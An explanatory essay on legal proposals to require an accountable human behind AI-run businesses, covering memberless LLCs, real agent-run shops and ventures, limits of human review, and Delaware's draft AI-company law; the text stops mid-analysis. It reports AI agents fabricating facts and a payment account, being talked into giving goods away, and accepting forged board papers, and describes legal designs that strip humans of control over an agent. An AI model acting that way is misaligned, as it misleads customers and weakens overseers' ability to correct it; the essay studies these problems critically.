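# Requiring an accountable human for AI-operated businesses

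## The accountability gap in AI-run businesses and the proposed remedy

In an AI-run business, AI agents make and carry out the day-to-day decisions, and no human approves most of them. An AI agent is software that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as placing orders or moving money, with little human intervention. Some lawmakers and legal scholars want every such business to have an accountable human behind it. This would be a living person who is legally answerable for what the business does and has something to lose if it does wrong. The requirement is meant to give injured people someone to hold responsible and, more ambitiously, to keep people in real control of firms that could otherwise drift from human direction.

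Suppose an AI agent runs a small company that sells phone chargers online. The agent picks suppliers, agrees to terms by email, pays invoices from the company's account and sets prices. It finds a cheaper factory, orders 10,000 chargers and pays in full. The chargers overheat and cause $300,000 of fire damage to customers, but the company has only $20,000 left. No human chose the factory, and nobody looked at the order until the complaints arrived.

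The company is liable for the damage first, since it sold the chargers. But its owners have limited liability, so they can lose what they invested but do not owe the company's debts. The customers therefore share $20,000, or about seven cents on the dollar. They could also seek compensation from the factory, if they can find it, or from the agent's developer, if they can show that the software was defective. If a manager had ordered the cheapest chargers without asking for a safety certificate, the customers' lawyers would know whom to question, but in this case there may be no person who made such a decision.

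### What company law already demands

Company law in many places already requires at least one human director. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, which governs many of the largest American companies, puts a board of directors in charge of managing the corporation and says every director "shall be a natural person", meaning a human being rather than a company or other legal entity. Britain's Companies Act 2006 is looser, requiring only that at least one director be a natural person. South African directors must also be natural persons, and an opinion writer in Daily Maverick, a South African news outlet, argues that they may delegate their duties but cannot abdicate them to an algorithm. The writer adds that South African law protects directors who rely on employees, professional advisers or board committees, all of whom are people. A director who simply trusted a machine would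 seem to fall outside that protection.

If the charger company is a Delaware corporation, it must have at least one human director, but this adds only limited accountability. The director need not own shares or attend a meeting, can approve decisions by electronic message, and can sign a consent that takes effect up to 60 days later. The statute requires only that the business be run "by or under the direction of" the board, and telling an AI agent to run it arguably counts as direction. The Delaware Code also protects directors who rely in good faith on the corporation's records, and its text does not settle whether a report that an AI agent has written into those records counts. Delaware judges do hold directors to duties of care and loyalty, but directors owe those duties to the corporation and its shareholders, so a customer whose kitchen burned cannot ordinarily invoke them.

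### A company with no human inside

A business can also be a limited liability company (LLC), which has members instead of shareholders and needs no board. A private contract, the operating agreement, sets its internal rules, and American LLC statutes give the parties wide freedom in writing it.

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, saw in this freedom a way for software to hold the practical powers of a legal person. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, proposed an LLC with no members at all as the legal shell for software that does business on its own account. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out the route in four steps:

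1. A person, the founder, creates an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which the company will take whatever actions the software determines.
3. The founder transfers to the LLC the equipment that the software runs on, and any intellectual property that could tie it to someone else.
4. The founder withdraws, and the LLC has no members left.

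The company that remains can own property, sign contracts, sue and hold shares, and no person has a say in its internal decisions. The software running it does not need to be sophisticated. One of Bayern's examples is a broker of cloud computing. The company would need a way to hire a lawyer, because a company that ignores a lawsuit loses by default, but the founder can put one on retainer before leaving.

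Such an LLC could also own a Delaware corporation. Majority shareholders can usually remove a director with or without cause, so the software could then dismiss the human director that the natural-person rule requires.

Matthew Scherer, who answered Bayern in a series of essays and a law-review article, thinks courts would stop the scheme at step 4. He argues that an LLC that loses its last member stops being an LLC. New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation of one or more persons, and LLC statutes are generally written on the assumption that members or managers run the company. Bayern replies that a definition does not override a statute's operative rules. Virginia's statute lets an LLC come into existence with no members and sets no default deadline for finding one. The uniform act, a model text that states can adopt, gives an LLC 90 days without members before it dissolves,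 and Bayern reads it as letting the operating agreement change that period. Even after dissolution, the LLC continues to exist while it is wound up, which can take years.

He also doubts that the question would reach a judge early enough to matter. Suppose a robot-controlled LLC buys a house for $350,000, and the neighbours discover who controls it and sue eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000. It is hard to say whom the robot has wronged, or who should get the house. An online business might have completed millions of transactions before anyone objected.

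Both men are predicting what judges would do, and Scherer may be right that judges would find a way to refuse. Legislatures have an easier task because, as Bayern concedes, they could repeal the provisions he relies on. But American courts leave an entity's internal governance to the law of the state that formed it, so one permissive state is enough to keep autonomous entities possible. In a post on the University of Oxford's law blog, Bayern (2019) concludes that only "a fundamental overhaul of business law" would prevent them.

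LLCs that keep members are a bigger problem for a human requirement than the memberless LLC. A founder can create two LLCs, make each a member of the other, and withdraw from both. A rule that every member must be human would prevent this, but not another of Bayern's designs, in which an LLC has 1,000 scattered members, each of whom was paid a small fee to join, and 990 of them must agree to any change to the operating agreement. If 20 have promised in advance to vote against everything, at most 980 can agree, so no change is possible. Bayern calls such members "powerless figureheads". A dishonest founder could more simply register a false name, since operating agreements are private and the uniform act requires only basic details in the public filing.

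In the simplest arrangement, the founder stays on as the sole member and can by default rewrite the operating agreement at any time. Bayern regards this as fragile because the software's freedom depends on one person's continued cooperation. That dependence is desirable for human control, but a carefully written agreement can remove the founder's power by requiring an outsider's approval for amendments. Whether any one human can change the software's instructions alone therefore matters much more than how many humans are in the entity.

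Scholars disagree about whether a legal shell for AI is dangerous. Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, warned in 2018 that human survival may depend on rejecting Bayern's premises. Daniel Gervais and John Nay were more hopeful, arguing in *Science* in 2023 that putting an AI agent inside a legal entity could make it easier to govern, because the entity gives the law a definite target. That seems right, but suing an entity with $20,000 in the bank would do little for people who have lost $300,000.

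### Attribution after the harm and direction before it

The law is fairly clear that blaming the machine is not a defense. Lawyers have traditionally treated a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it, so an unforeseen malfunction has the same consequences for the user as the failure of any other tool.

American statutes on electronic contracts build on this. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, as the law firm Baker McKenzie explains, covers "electronic agents", programs that initiate or respond to transactions "without review or action by an individual". A contract does not lose its force merely because such a program made it, as long as the law attributes the program's action to the person the contract would bind. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, has a similar rule. The charger company could not escape its purchase order by arguing that no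 human had read it.

California went further in 2025 with a statute that bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants may still raise other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, so a developer could try to show that nobody could have foreseen what a customer's agent did. According to Baker McKenzie, general agency law leads to a similar result. Courts will ask what permissions and credentials a company gave its agent, and what the company led outsiders to believe about the agent's authority.

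All of this settles who pays, but less fully than it seems to. Attribution leads to the principal, the person or entity an agent acts for, which may be a company. In the charger example, it leads back to the $20,000. With a memberless LLC, it ends at an entity with nobody in it.

Attribution also differs from direction in timing. It assigns a loss to someone after the loss has happened, whereas direction depends on what a person knew and could do beforehand: whether anyone saw that the agent had changed factories, understood why that might matter, and had the authority to hold the payment. An AI-run business with generous insurance that pays every valid claim within a week meets every requirement for attribution, but it may still have no human directing it.

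Attribution can produce direction indirectly, because people who expect to pay for harm often take care to prevent it. But this incentive works only on someone who has enough to lose, expects claimants to find them, and can change what the agent does. Limited liability reduces what that person can lose, private operating agreements can make them harder to find, and voting rules like Bayern's can remove their control over the agent altogether. If compensation were the only concern, compulsory insurance would probably serve the charger customers better than a named individual, since few individuals have $300,000 to spare. The case for an accountable human rests mainly on wanting someone to be in charge.

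### The forms the requirement can take

The most direct version of the requirement obliges the business to name a natural person as its director, manager or responsible officer. The rules on directors already require this of corporations. The question has become pressing in Delaware, where a 2026 draft bill would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), an entity managed by an AI agent. The obvious weakness is that a business can appoint a nominee, who holds the post in name while another person or system makes the decisions.

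Alternatively, the law could require each AI agent to carry an agent identifier, a registered code that lets others trace the agent to its principal. American cybersecurity agencies list the difficulty of tracing responsibility for decisions among the risks of AI agents, according to Baker McKenzie's summary of their guidance. An identifier would help with this, and the charger company's suppliers and customers would at least know whom they were dealing with. But the code would lead to an accountable human only if the principal is a person or the register must also include a person's name.

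The state can also require a licence to run certain kinds of business through AI agents. Before any harm occurs, an authority can refuse the licence or attach conditions, such as requiring a human to approve large payments. The threat of losing the licence can deter even a company with no assets, since the company cannot trade without it. But licensing is slow and expensive, burdens harmless businesses along with risky ones, and depends on an authority that can judge what it is licensing.

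Lawmakers can combine these devices, and a licence will often require a named person in any case.

### Whether compulsion changes what firms do

Two well-known papers in the sociology of organisations give reasons to expect different outcomes if a legislature adopts some version of the requirement and businesses obey it.

DiMaggio and Powell (1983), in *The Iron Cage Revisited*, asked why organisations are so similar, and argued that the pressure towards bureaucracy now comes more from the state and the professions than from competition. Besides imitation and professional norms, they describe coercive isomorphism, in which organisations grow alike because the law or other organisations they depend on compel them to adopt the same structures. South Korea may be an example. Baek (2014) argues that Korean firms adopted ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, in response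 to a 1995 law promoting environmentally friendly industry. The law was probably not the only influence, since firms were also more likely to adopt the standard when large firms in their industry had done so or when they had links to consultants who marketed it. If AI-run businesses responded in the same way, a legal requirement for an accountable human would make them resemble ordinary firms, with a person at the head. Banks and insurers could add to the pressure by refusing to deal with a business that could not name such a person.

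The resemblance may be superficial. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argue that organisations often adopt a structure because it makes them look legitimate, then decouple it from their daily work. For example, a firm needs No Smoking signs, "regardless of their enforcement", to avoid charges of negligence and perhaps closure by the state. Requiring an accountable human could similarly produce ceremonial accountability, in which a responsible person exists on paper but lacks the power, information or exposure to affect what the business does. The Daily Maverick article gives a smaller example, in which a recruiter who simply confirms an AI tool's rejection of an applicant is rubber-stamping, so having a human in the process changes nothing.

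These predictions are compatible. Boxenbaum's *Isomorphism diffusion and decoupling* treats growing similarity and decoupling as separate claims about organisations, and a law could easily produce both. Every AI-run business would have a human at its head, but few of those people would direct anything. There is some reason to expect this outcome by default. Meyer and Rowan think ceremony flourishes where outsiders find results hard to evaluate, and checking that a form has a name on it is much easier than checking that the person named is in charge. They add that outside bodies, including government agencies, often prefer to take credentials at face value.

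Meyer and Rowan take no position on whether decoupled organisations do worse overall. They observe that such organisations keep working because committed staff solve problems informally behind the official structure. This is less reassuring for an AI-run business, which may have very few staff to do so.

Whether a requirement gives a human real direction or only supplies a name therefore depends on its details, and four questions bring most of them out:

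1. Who must be named? A rule that accepts a company as the responsible party may never reach a living person.
2. What power and information do they have? The charger company's director would have needed to see the change of factory before the money left, and to be able to stop the payment without anyone else's consent.
3. What do they stand to lose? It might be money, a career, a licence or their liberty, and for a nominee on a small fee it might be almost nothing.
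4. Who checks? Somebody has to look past the filing and find out whether the person named is actually making decisions, and has to be able to act on the answer.

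## AI-run businesses already operating and what their humans do

Several real businesses have tried to operate much as the charger company does. Their operators have published accounts of what the software did and, less consistently, what people did. Most of these accounts come from companies with something to sell, so their claims of full autonomy are less credible than their admissions of failure.

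### Manfred and the name on the tax form

On 1 May 2026 ClawBank, a small American firm that sells legal and financial services for AI agents, announced that an agent called Manfred had set up its own company. BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026) describes the steps. Manfred filled in Form SS-4 to apply for an Employer Identification Number (EIN), the number a business uses with the American tax agency, and received it in seconds. Manfred then opened a federally insured bank account in the company's name and set up a cryptocurrency wallet. BlockEden.xyz, which sells infrastructure to the crypto industry, writes that no human signed the founding documents or typed anything into the tax agency's website. ClawBank's founder, Justice Conder, calls the result a "zero-human company".

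The IRS's rules are hard to reconcile with that description. According to the IRS's *Responsible parties and nominees*, every applicant for an EIN must give the name and taxpayer number of a responsible party, who "must be a person, not an entity" unless the applicant is a government body. The responsible party is someone who owns or effectively controls the business and directly or indirectly manages its funds. Nominees do not qualify, and the IRS defines a nominee as someone with limited authority to act while the entity is being formed and little or no control over its assets. According to an IRS manual, anyone who files online on another's behalf also needs the taxpayer's signed authorization.

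So Manfred's application very probably included a living person's name and number, and if Manfred filed it for that person, there should also be a human signature somewhere. The person's identity is not publicly known. Conder is the obvious candidate, but this is a guess based on his role, and ClawBank has said only that the company operates within existing American frameworks. According to BlockEden.xyz, either ClawBank named a human, in which case Manfred is not the controller on record, or the form contained statements that the IRS would consider inaccurate.

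The first is much more likely, and it need not involve deceit. A sole owner who could close Manfred's bank account arguably controls the company and indirectly manages its money, even without ever looking at a transaction. The IRS rule therefore requires a person who could take charge, but it lets that person leave everything to software.

The rule's purpose also limits how well it provides an accountable human. It gives the tax agency someone to deal with, but being named on the form does not by itself make that person liable to customers. The IRS tells a business that has listed a nominee to correct the entry. The National Law Review reports that the agency has promised enforcement against misuse of EIN applications and issues only one number per responsible party per day. Even with that limit, one person could be named as the responsible party for 365 new companies a year.

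BlockEden.xyz suggests that the federal Corporate Transparency Act would require an AI-run business to disclose the human who owns or controls it. That looks out of date, because the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from this reporting in March 2025.

Banks do their own checks. Meow, a company that lets AI agents operate its business accounts, says in its guide *Business Banking Account for an LLC* that a bank needs photo identification from each authorized signer and details of anyone who owns 25% or more of the company. Software has no photo identification, so a person has to take part, but their role can be brief. In Meow's *Form Your LLC in Claude*, a founder describes having Claude, Anthropic's AI model, form a Delaware LLC, apply for the EIN and prepare the bank application. The founder gave a Social Security number, a driving licence and a selfie to a separate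 identity service, and calls this "the only human-touch step". Borrowing can work the same way. In The Paypers' *Bank of Bots rolls out financial infrastructure for AI agents*, an agent applies for a loan, signs the agreement with a cryptographic key and receives the money, while its human operator completes only the identity check.

In these cases, a credential satisfies the legal requirement for a human once, at the start. Whether that person directs anything later depends on the settings they choose. Meow's defaults are fairly cautious. Its *AI Agents Can Now Open and Run Your Business Bank Account* says agents cannot move money unilaterally unless the customer allows it, and the customer can cap each payment and each day's spending. A cap like this would have stopped the charger company's agent from paying the new factory in full. But the customer can also switch the permissions on and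 forget about them.

A later episode shows more of what Conder does between filings. In July 2026 ClawBank and a partner said that two of ClawBank's incorporated agents had negotiated and signed a contract for a logo. Conder told the crypto news outlet Unchained, in *ClawBank and Shodai Say Two AI Agents Have Signed the First Ricardian*, that he had given them "one goal", to find another legal entity and buy or sell something. The agents agreed on what to trade, the price and the deadline. Nat Eliason, an entrepreneur whose agent Felix runs another self-described zero-human company, appears to be similarly hands-off. The host of Bankless' *Building a Million Dollar Zero Human Company with OpenClaw* (2026) says Felix's original mission was to make a million dollars and that it is 10% of the way there. Choosing a goal is a form of direction, but a person who did only that at the charger company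 would not have learned that the factory had changed.

ClawBank is also selling the arrangement. According to Redwerk's *Responsibility Gap* (2026), customers can order an American company with an EIN and put an agent in charge from the first day. Manfred is little evidence of how such a company behaves, because it had paperwork and a plan to trade cryptocurrency but not much of a business record.

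### Shops run by Claude

Better evidence comes from Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by giving them real businesses. *Project Vend* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office that Claude ran for about a month in the spring of 2025. The shop was a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers over the office's messaging system. Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves for an hourly fee and, without telling Claudius, also acted as its wholesalers.

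Claudius was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests and refused orders for harmful items, but it was bad at making money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs about $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. For a while it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount although they were nearly all of its customers. After a complaint, it announced that it would stop, but it was offering discounts again within days. After an employee asked for a tungsten cube, it bought a batch of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to under $800.

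The oddest failure lasted from 31 March to 1 April. Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, then said it would deliver orders in person wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees pointed out that it had no body, it tried to alert Anthropic's security team. Anthropic does not know exactly why this began or how it ended.

Anthropic gave Claudius newer models and better tools in the second half of 2025, along with an AI "chief executive" called Seymour Cash. *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reports that weeks with a negative margin largely disappeared. The AI executive seems to have contributed little to this improvement. It cut discounts by about 80%, but approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Anthropic found it more useful to make Claudius follow procedures, such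 as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

People, often customers, caught the more serious mistakes. The agents were ready to agree to a contract fixing the price of onions for future delivery until an employee mentioned that a 1958 federal law bans trading in onion futures. Claudius also offered to hire someone as a security guard at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage, and an employee objected. These customers worked at an AI company and enjoyed testing the shop. Ordinary customers have less reason to check whether a seller's supply contracts are legal.

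A similar shop did worse in The Wall Street Journal's newsroom, as *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (Stern, 2025) describes. Reporters talked Claudius into setting its prices to zero, and it bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, which it gave away. After Andon Labs added the AI chief executive, a reporter presented forged board documents suspending the executive's powers. The agents accepted them, although a human director would have known whether the board had met. The shop ended more than $1,000 in debt.

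In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco on a three-year lease and put an agent called Luna in charge. Luna chose the goods and the opening hours, advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and hired staff. Andon Labs says in its account of the shop that it formally employs everyone who works there and guarantees their pay, so that nobody's livelihood depends on the agent's judgment alone. This is the only one of these cases in which an identifiable company openly keeps a specific legal duty, though the duty falls on the company rather than on an accountable human.

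A café in Stockholm followed, run by an agent called Mona. The Associated Press reported in May 2026 that it had taken more than $5,700 in sales since mid-April but had less than $5,000 left of an initial budget of over $21,000, much of it spent on setting up. Mona had also ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for a very small café, as well as tinned tomatoes that weren't used in any of its dishes. The baristas noticed because they saw the boxes arrive, but an online business whose goods go straight from factory to customer has nobody on site to see what is delivered.

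These shops were experiments, and their losses were small partly because the people behind them kept the budgets small. The models of 2026 are also much better than the one that bought the metal cubes. But a business that makes fewer mistakes can handle far more transactions, and people would then have to find rarer mistakes among more actions.

### How much one person can review

Suppose a business has 50 agents, each taking 400 consequential actions a day, such as accepting an order, changing a price or paying a supplier. A person who spends two minutes on each action can review 240 in an eight-hour day, or 1.2% of the 20,000 total. Reviewing all of them would take 84 people, too many for the business to still count as AI-run.

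If the reviewer picks actions at random, a single harmful action has a 1.2% chance of being in the sample. The charger company's order to the new factory was a single action, so a random review would almost certainly have missed it.

Random review is a reasonable way to find repeated faults, which are much easier to catch than single ones, but a poor way to prevent disasters. If a bug makes the agents overcharge 100 customers in a day, each overcharge has a 98.8% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that all 100 are left out is 0.988^100, or about 30%. The reviewer therefore has about a 70% chance of seeing at least one, which rises to about 91% if the bug continues for a second day.

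A sensible overseer would check the riskiest actions rather than a random sample. If only 50 of the day's actions are payments above $5,000, a person can check all of them in under two hours, and the factory order would probably have been one. Selective checking is the best reply to the claim that one human cannot direct a large AI-run business, since executives of ordinary companies do not read every invoice either. It works as long as somebody can identify the dangerous actions in advance. Size is a useful guide for payments, but a charger's price does not show whether it will catch fire. An agent that splits a large order into ten small ones would also stay under the limit, even without intending to evade it.

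The model also leaves out timing. A reviewer who checks the day's actions in the evening may find the overcharging bug after all 100 customers have paid. The business can refund them, but if it has paid a factory that will not return the money, a later review does little good. To direct such a payment, the person has to see it before it is approved, and each approval slows down a business whose main advantage may be speed.

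Two minutes is also a guess. It is long enough to compare an invoice with an order, but checking whether a factory's safety certificate is genuine could take a day. The model's most important assumption is that a reviewer who looks at a faulty action will recognise the fault.

### Whether the reviewer recognises the fault

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a technology policy scholar at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used by governments. Some forbid decisions made solely by a machine, some stress that officials may overrule it, and others require meaningful human involvement. Green compared these expectations with experiments on how people use algorithmic advice and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask. They are poor at telling good advice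 from bad, and they both defer to bad advice and override good advice.

Green's second criticism is that such policies make matters worse by making faulty systems look safe. An agency can adopt an algorithm it would otherwise have had to reject, on the grounds that a human will catch the errors. The blame for those errors can then fall on a front-line operator who had little power to prevent them. Green would instead require the agency to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would be able to review both before the system goes into use.

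His review covers governments, where an algorithm typically advises an official on one case at a time. Someone overseeing 50 agents has less time for each decision and usually less information about it, so the problem is probably worse for them.

Experiments since then mostly support him. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Accuracy in the most experienced group fell from 82% to about 45%, so expertise helped a good deal but did not remove the effect.

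These figures can go into the calculation about the overcharging bug, although a wrong price is easier to spot than a tumour. If the reviewer has a 45% chance of recognising each faulty action they review, the chance of catching the bug on the first day falls from 70% to about 42%. With a 20% chance, it falls to about 21%. Even these estimates assume that the reviewer has an independent chance of noticing the fault each time. A reviewer who does not know the rule that the agents are breaking will approve the same fault every time, so a larger sample will not help.

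People trained to use AI can still follow its wrong advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor worked through six written cases with recommendations from a chatbot. Half of the doctors received accurate recommendations throughout, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group scored about 85% on diagnostic reasoning and the second about 73%. The trial was small, and without an untrained group it cannot show how much the training helped.

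Having something to lose may not be enough either. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people reasoning problems that have a tempting wrong answer, along with a chatbot secretly set to be right or wrong. Compared with people working alone, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. In another experiment, paying people for each correct answer and giving them immediate feedback improved their performance, but a faulty chatbot still lowered it. The payments were small, and a person who could lose a career might well be more careful. Immediate feedback is harder to reproduce in a business than incentives are, because the consequences of choosing a bad supplier may take months to appear.

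A human can still add something. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. But where people were better than the AI at the task, the combination tended to beat both. An overseer is therefore most useful on questions they understand better than the agent does, as with the employee who knew about onion futures. A nominee with no knowledge of the trade would rarely know more than the agent.

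### What rules now ask of overseers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets more detailed requirements for overseers than most laws do. Businesses that use a high-risk AI system must assign its oversight to natural persons with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must give them the support they need. The system's provider must design it so that these people can understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. Under the Act, they should also remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine, though people can know about this tendency and still have it.

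These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them, according to the National Law Review article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as employment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

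Many AI-run businesses will fall outside the Act's duties, because these depend on what the AI is used for and not on how the company is managed. An agent that interviews and selects job applicants in the EU, as Luna did in San Francisco, would generally be high-risk, while one that buys chargers from an unknown factory generally would not. Fines for neglecting the duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but the business that uses the system pays them, so the overseer may have nothing personally at stake beyond their job.

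Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to limit in advance what an agent can access and do, and to choose checkpoints at which it must wait for human approval, particularly before actions that are high-stakes or hard to reverse. It also recommends keeping approval requests short and clear enough for a person to judge, training overseers to recognise common failures, auditing whether the oversight is effective, and using automated monitoring for actions that no person will see.

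This approach fits the shop experiments and the arithmetic better, since it reserves a person's attention for the few actions where stopping the agent matters most. The advice to audit the overseers also partly meets Green's demand for evidence. A business could do this cheaply by planting known faults among the actions awaiting review and counting how many its overseer catches. But the framework leaves each organisation to judge its own results, and a business that finds its overseer misses most of the faults doesn't have to tell anyone.

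Neither text specifies how many agents one person may oversee. But the EU's rules require oversight to match a system's risks and degree of autonomy, so a regulator could object to one trained and authorized employee watching 50 agents. The regulator would have to argue this case by case, and would first need to know how many of the 20,000 actions the employee had seen.

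## Delaware's draft law for companies managed by an AI agent

Delaware is considering a law that would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), a company managed by an AI agent. Nobody would have to watch the agent from day to day, whereas the European and Singaporean rules call for businesses to have people oversee their AI. The state would try to contain the risk by requiring minimum capital, records and a committee that can shut the company down. The proposal, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is a draft bill dated 2 June 2026 that no legislator had introduced by late November.

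The draft creates a legal form, the AIC, and a regulatory sandbox to test it in. A regulatory sandbox is a temporary programme in which a state lets approved firms try something new under supervision, often with exemptions from ordinary rules. AICs could exist only inside this sandbox, which would last 30 months, and no single test could run for more than 24 months.

### How an AIC would operate

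If the people behind the charger company want to turn it into an AIC, they need a Delaware entity, such as a corporation or an LLC, to apply. The entity must describe what the agent will do and the risks this poses to the public, list the laws from which it wants an exemption, prove that it has enough capital, and swear that it can switch the agent off.

The application goes to a committee with ten voting members. The Secretary of State chairs it, and the other nine are the Attorney General, the Chief Justice, the chair of the state's AI Commission, two lawyers, two people with experience in AI, and two others whom the Secretary picks. The committee normally has 30 days to decide, and applicants cannot appeal. An agency that administers a rule can veto an exemption from it.

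If the committee approves, the applicant forms the AIC, becomes its only member (roughly, its sole owner), and designates an AI agent as manager. The applicant also files a statement of purpose describing the business in reasonable detail. The purpose can be anything lawful except banking, but a court can dissolve an AIC that acts outside its stated purpose. The agent must keep a signed record of every action it takes.

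During the test, an AIC may deal only with other legal entities, so the charger company could not sell directly to the public. It could sell to a shop, which could then sell the chargers to the public. Before dealing with the shop, the company would have to disclose who its member is, that the law limits the member's liability, that the state does not endorse the test, when the test will end and where to complain.

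The Secretary of State can suspend a test immediately and order the AIC dissolved if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the member is breaking the law or harming Delaware's residents. The member can appeal only to the committee that the Secretary chairs. A creditor or the Attorney General can also ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to dissolve an AIC that is short of capital.

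An AIC that loses its member dissolves, and no AIC can be the member of another. These rules block Bayern's memberless company and his pair of companies that own each other, but only for AICs. An AIC's member may be an LLC, so a founder could try the same designs with that LLC.

### The two people the draft requires

Under Delaware's draft law, the member of an AIC, a new legal entity for AI agents, would always be something like a company, a partnership or a trust. Only an entity can apply to the sandbox, the applicant has to become the member, and the definition of "entity" excludes individuals. John Nay, who runs Norm Ai, a company that encodes law into AI systems, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, describe the member more broadly as "a person or an entity" in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026).

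The draft requires an individual in each of two roles, and the same person could fill both. The applicant must name a point of contact for the committee. The member must designate a "member representative" to act on its behalf and give that person's name to the AIC's registered agent, the firm that accepts legal papers for the AIC.

The point of contact and the member representative have few duties. The point of contact answers the state's questions, and the application must disclose any criminal convictions or civil judgments against that person. The member representative receives lawsuits that the registered agent forwards. By accepting the post, the representative also consents to the jurisdiction of Delaware's courts in disputes about the AIC. This consent allows a court there to hear a case against the representative but doesn't give anyone grounds to sue. The draft does not require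 either person to read the agent's records or review any payments.

Their main legal risk under the draft comes from signing false filings. Anyone who signs a filing affirms under penalty of perjury that it is accurate, and a signer who knew it was wrong can owe damages to people who relied on it. The representative avoids this risk if somebody else signs for the member. Ordinary law still applies to both of them, so a representative who personally commits fraud would be liable for it.

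Under the draft, the member, which is an entity, owes duties of loyalty and care to the AIC. Only the member can sue in the AIC's name, so a member that neglected the AIC would have to sue itself. A court could appoint a receiver to wind up the AIC, and the receiver might be able to bring the claim.

The member can see every record, change the agent's abilities and training, and by default dissolve the company at any time. If the AIC loses its agent, the member must designate another within 30 days and run the business itself in the meantime. A representative who held these powers on the member's behalf could direct the AIC, but the draft lets the member decide how much power to give the representative. The operating agreement can also apparently remove the member's right to dissolve the company, since the draft does not list that right among the terms the agreement cannot change.

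The representative would also be hard for outsiders to find. The public certificate of formation names the member and the registered agent and may not include anything else. Counterparties learn the member's name, and the state's copy of the application is exempt from public-records requests. Oddly, the draft is stricter about the registered agent's office than about the AIC, since an individual must generally be present at the office during business hours.

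### Who pays when the money runs out

An AIC's debts are its own, and the member does not owe them just because it is the member. Counsel Stack's *Liability to third parties* (2026) reproduces much the same rule from Delaware's existing LLC Act. The draft adds that if the AIC was "adequately capitalized" when it acted, nobody can hold the member liable solely on the ground that the AIC was the member's instrument or agent. Lawyers use such arguments to hold an owner liable for treating a company as a mere tool. The old rule that a program is the tool of whoever uses it would make the AIC, but not its member, responsible for what the program does.

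The member is liable anyway if it used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or if it let the AIC do business that it knew, or should have known, was outside the statement of purpose. It also remains liable under other law for its own conduct. A member that carelessly built or configured a dangerous agent might therefore face a negligence claim. This may be victims' best way to get compensation, because it does not depend on how much capital the AIC had.

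Many legal claims depend on what a defendant knew or intended, which is hard to establish when the decision-maker is software. The draft would therefore have courts presume that the agent and the AIC know any fact that the agent holds or can derive from its structure, abilities and training. Courts would also presume that the agent intended its acts and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen.

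These presumptions are severe. A model trained on much of the internet can probably derive that uncertified chargers may overheat, so the court would start by presuming that the charger company knew this. If the fires were foreseeable, the court would also presume that the agent intended them, which it would not normally presume of a careless human manager. But the presumptions cover only the agent and the AIC, so they strengthen victims' claims against the company without giving it any more money to pay them.

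The agent's presumed knowledge might indirectly count against the member. The draft treats a violation as wilful if whoever committed it should have known that the law prohibits such conduct, and an agent trained on the statutes presumably should have known. Victims would still have to show that the member "used" the AIC to commit the violation, and a member that had left the agent alone would deny this. *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), a commentary by the Canadian law firm Fasken, describes the practical effect of the presumptions as uncertain.

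The Secretary of State would set the minimum capital. Suppose it is $250,000, and an AIC with slightly more than that in cash and no debts causes $3 million of harm. The draft can be read in two ways, under which the victims would recover very different amounts.

On the capped reading, the AIC had enough capital when the agent acted, so the liability shield applies. After the state collects any unpaid annual tax, the victims share about $250,000, roughly 8% of their losses.

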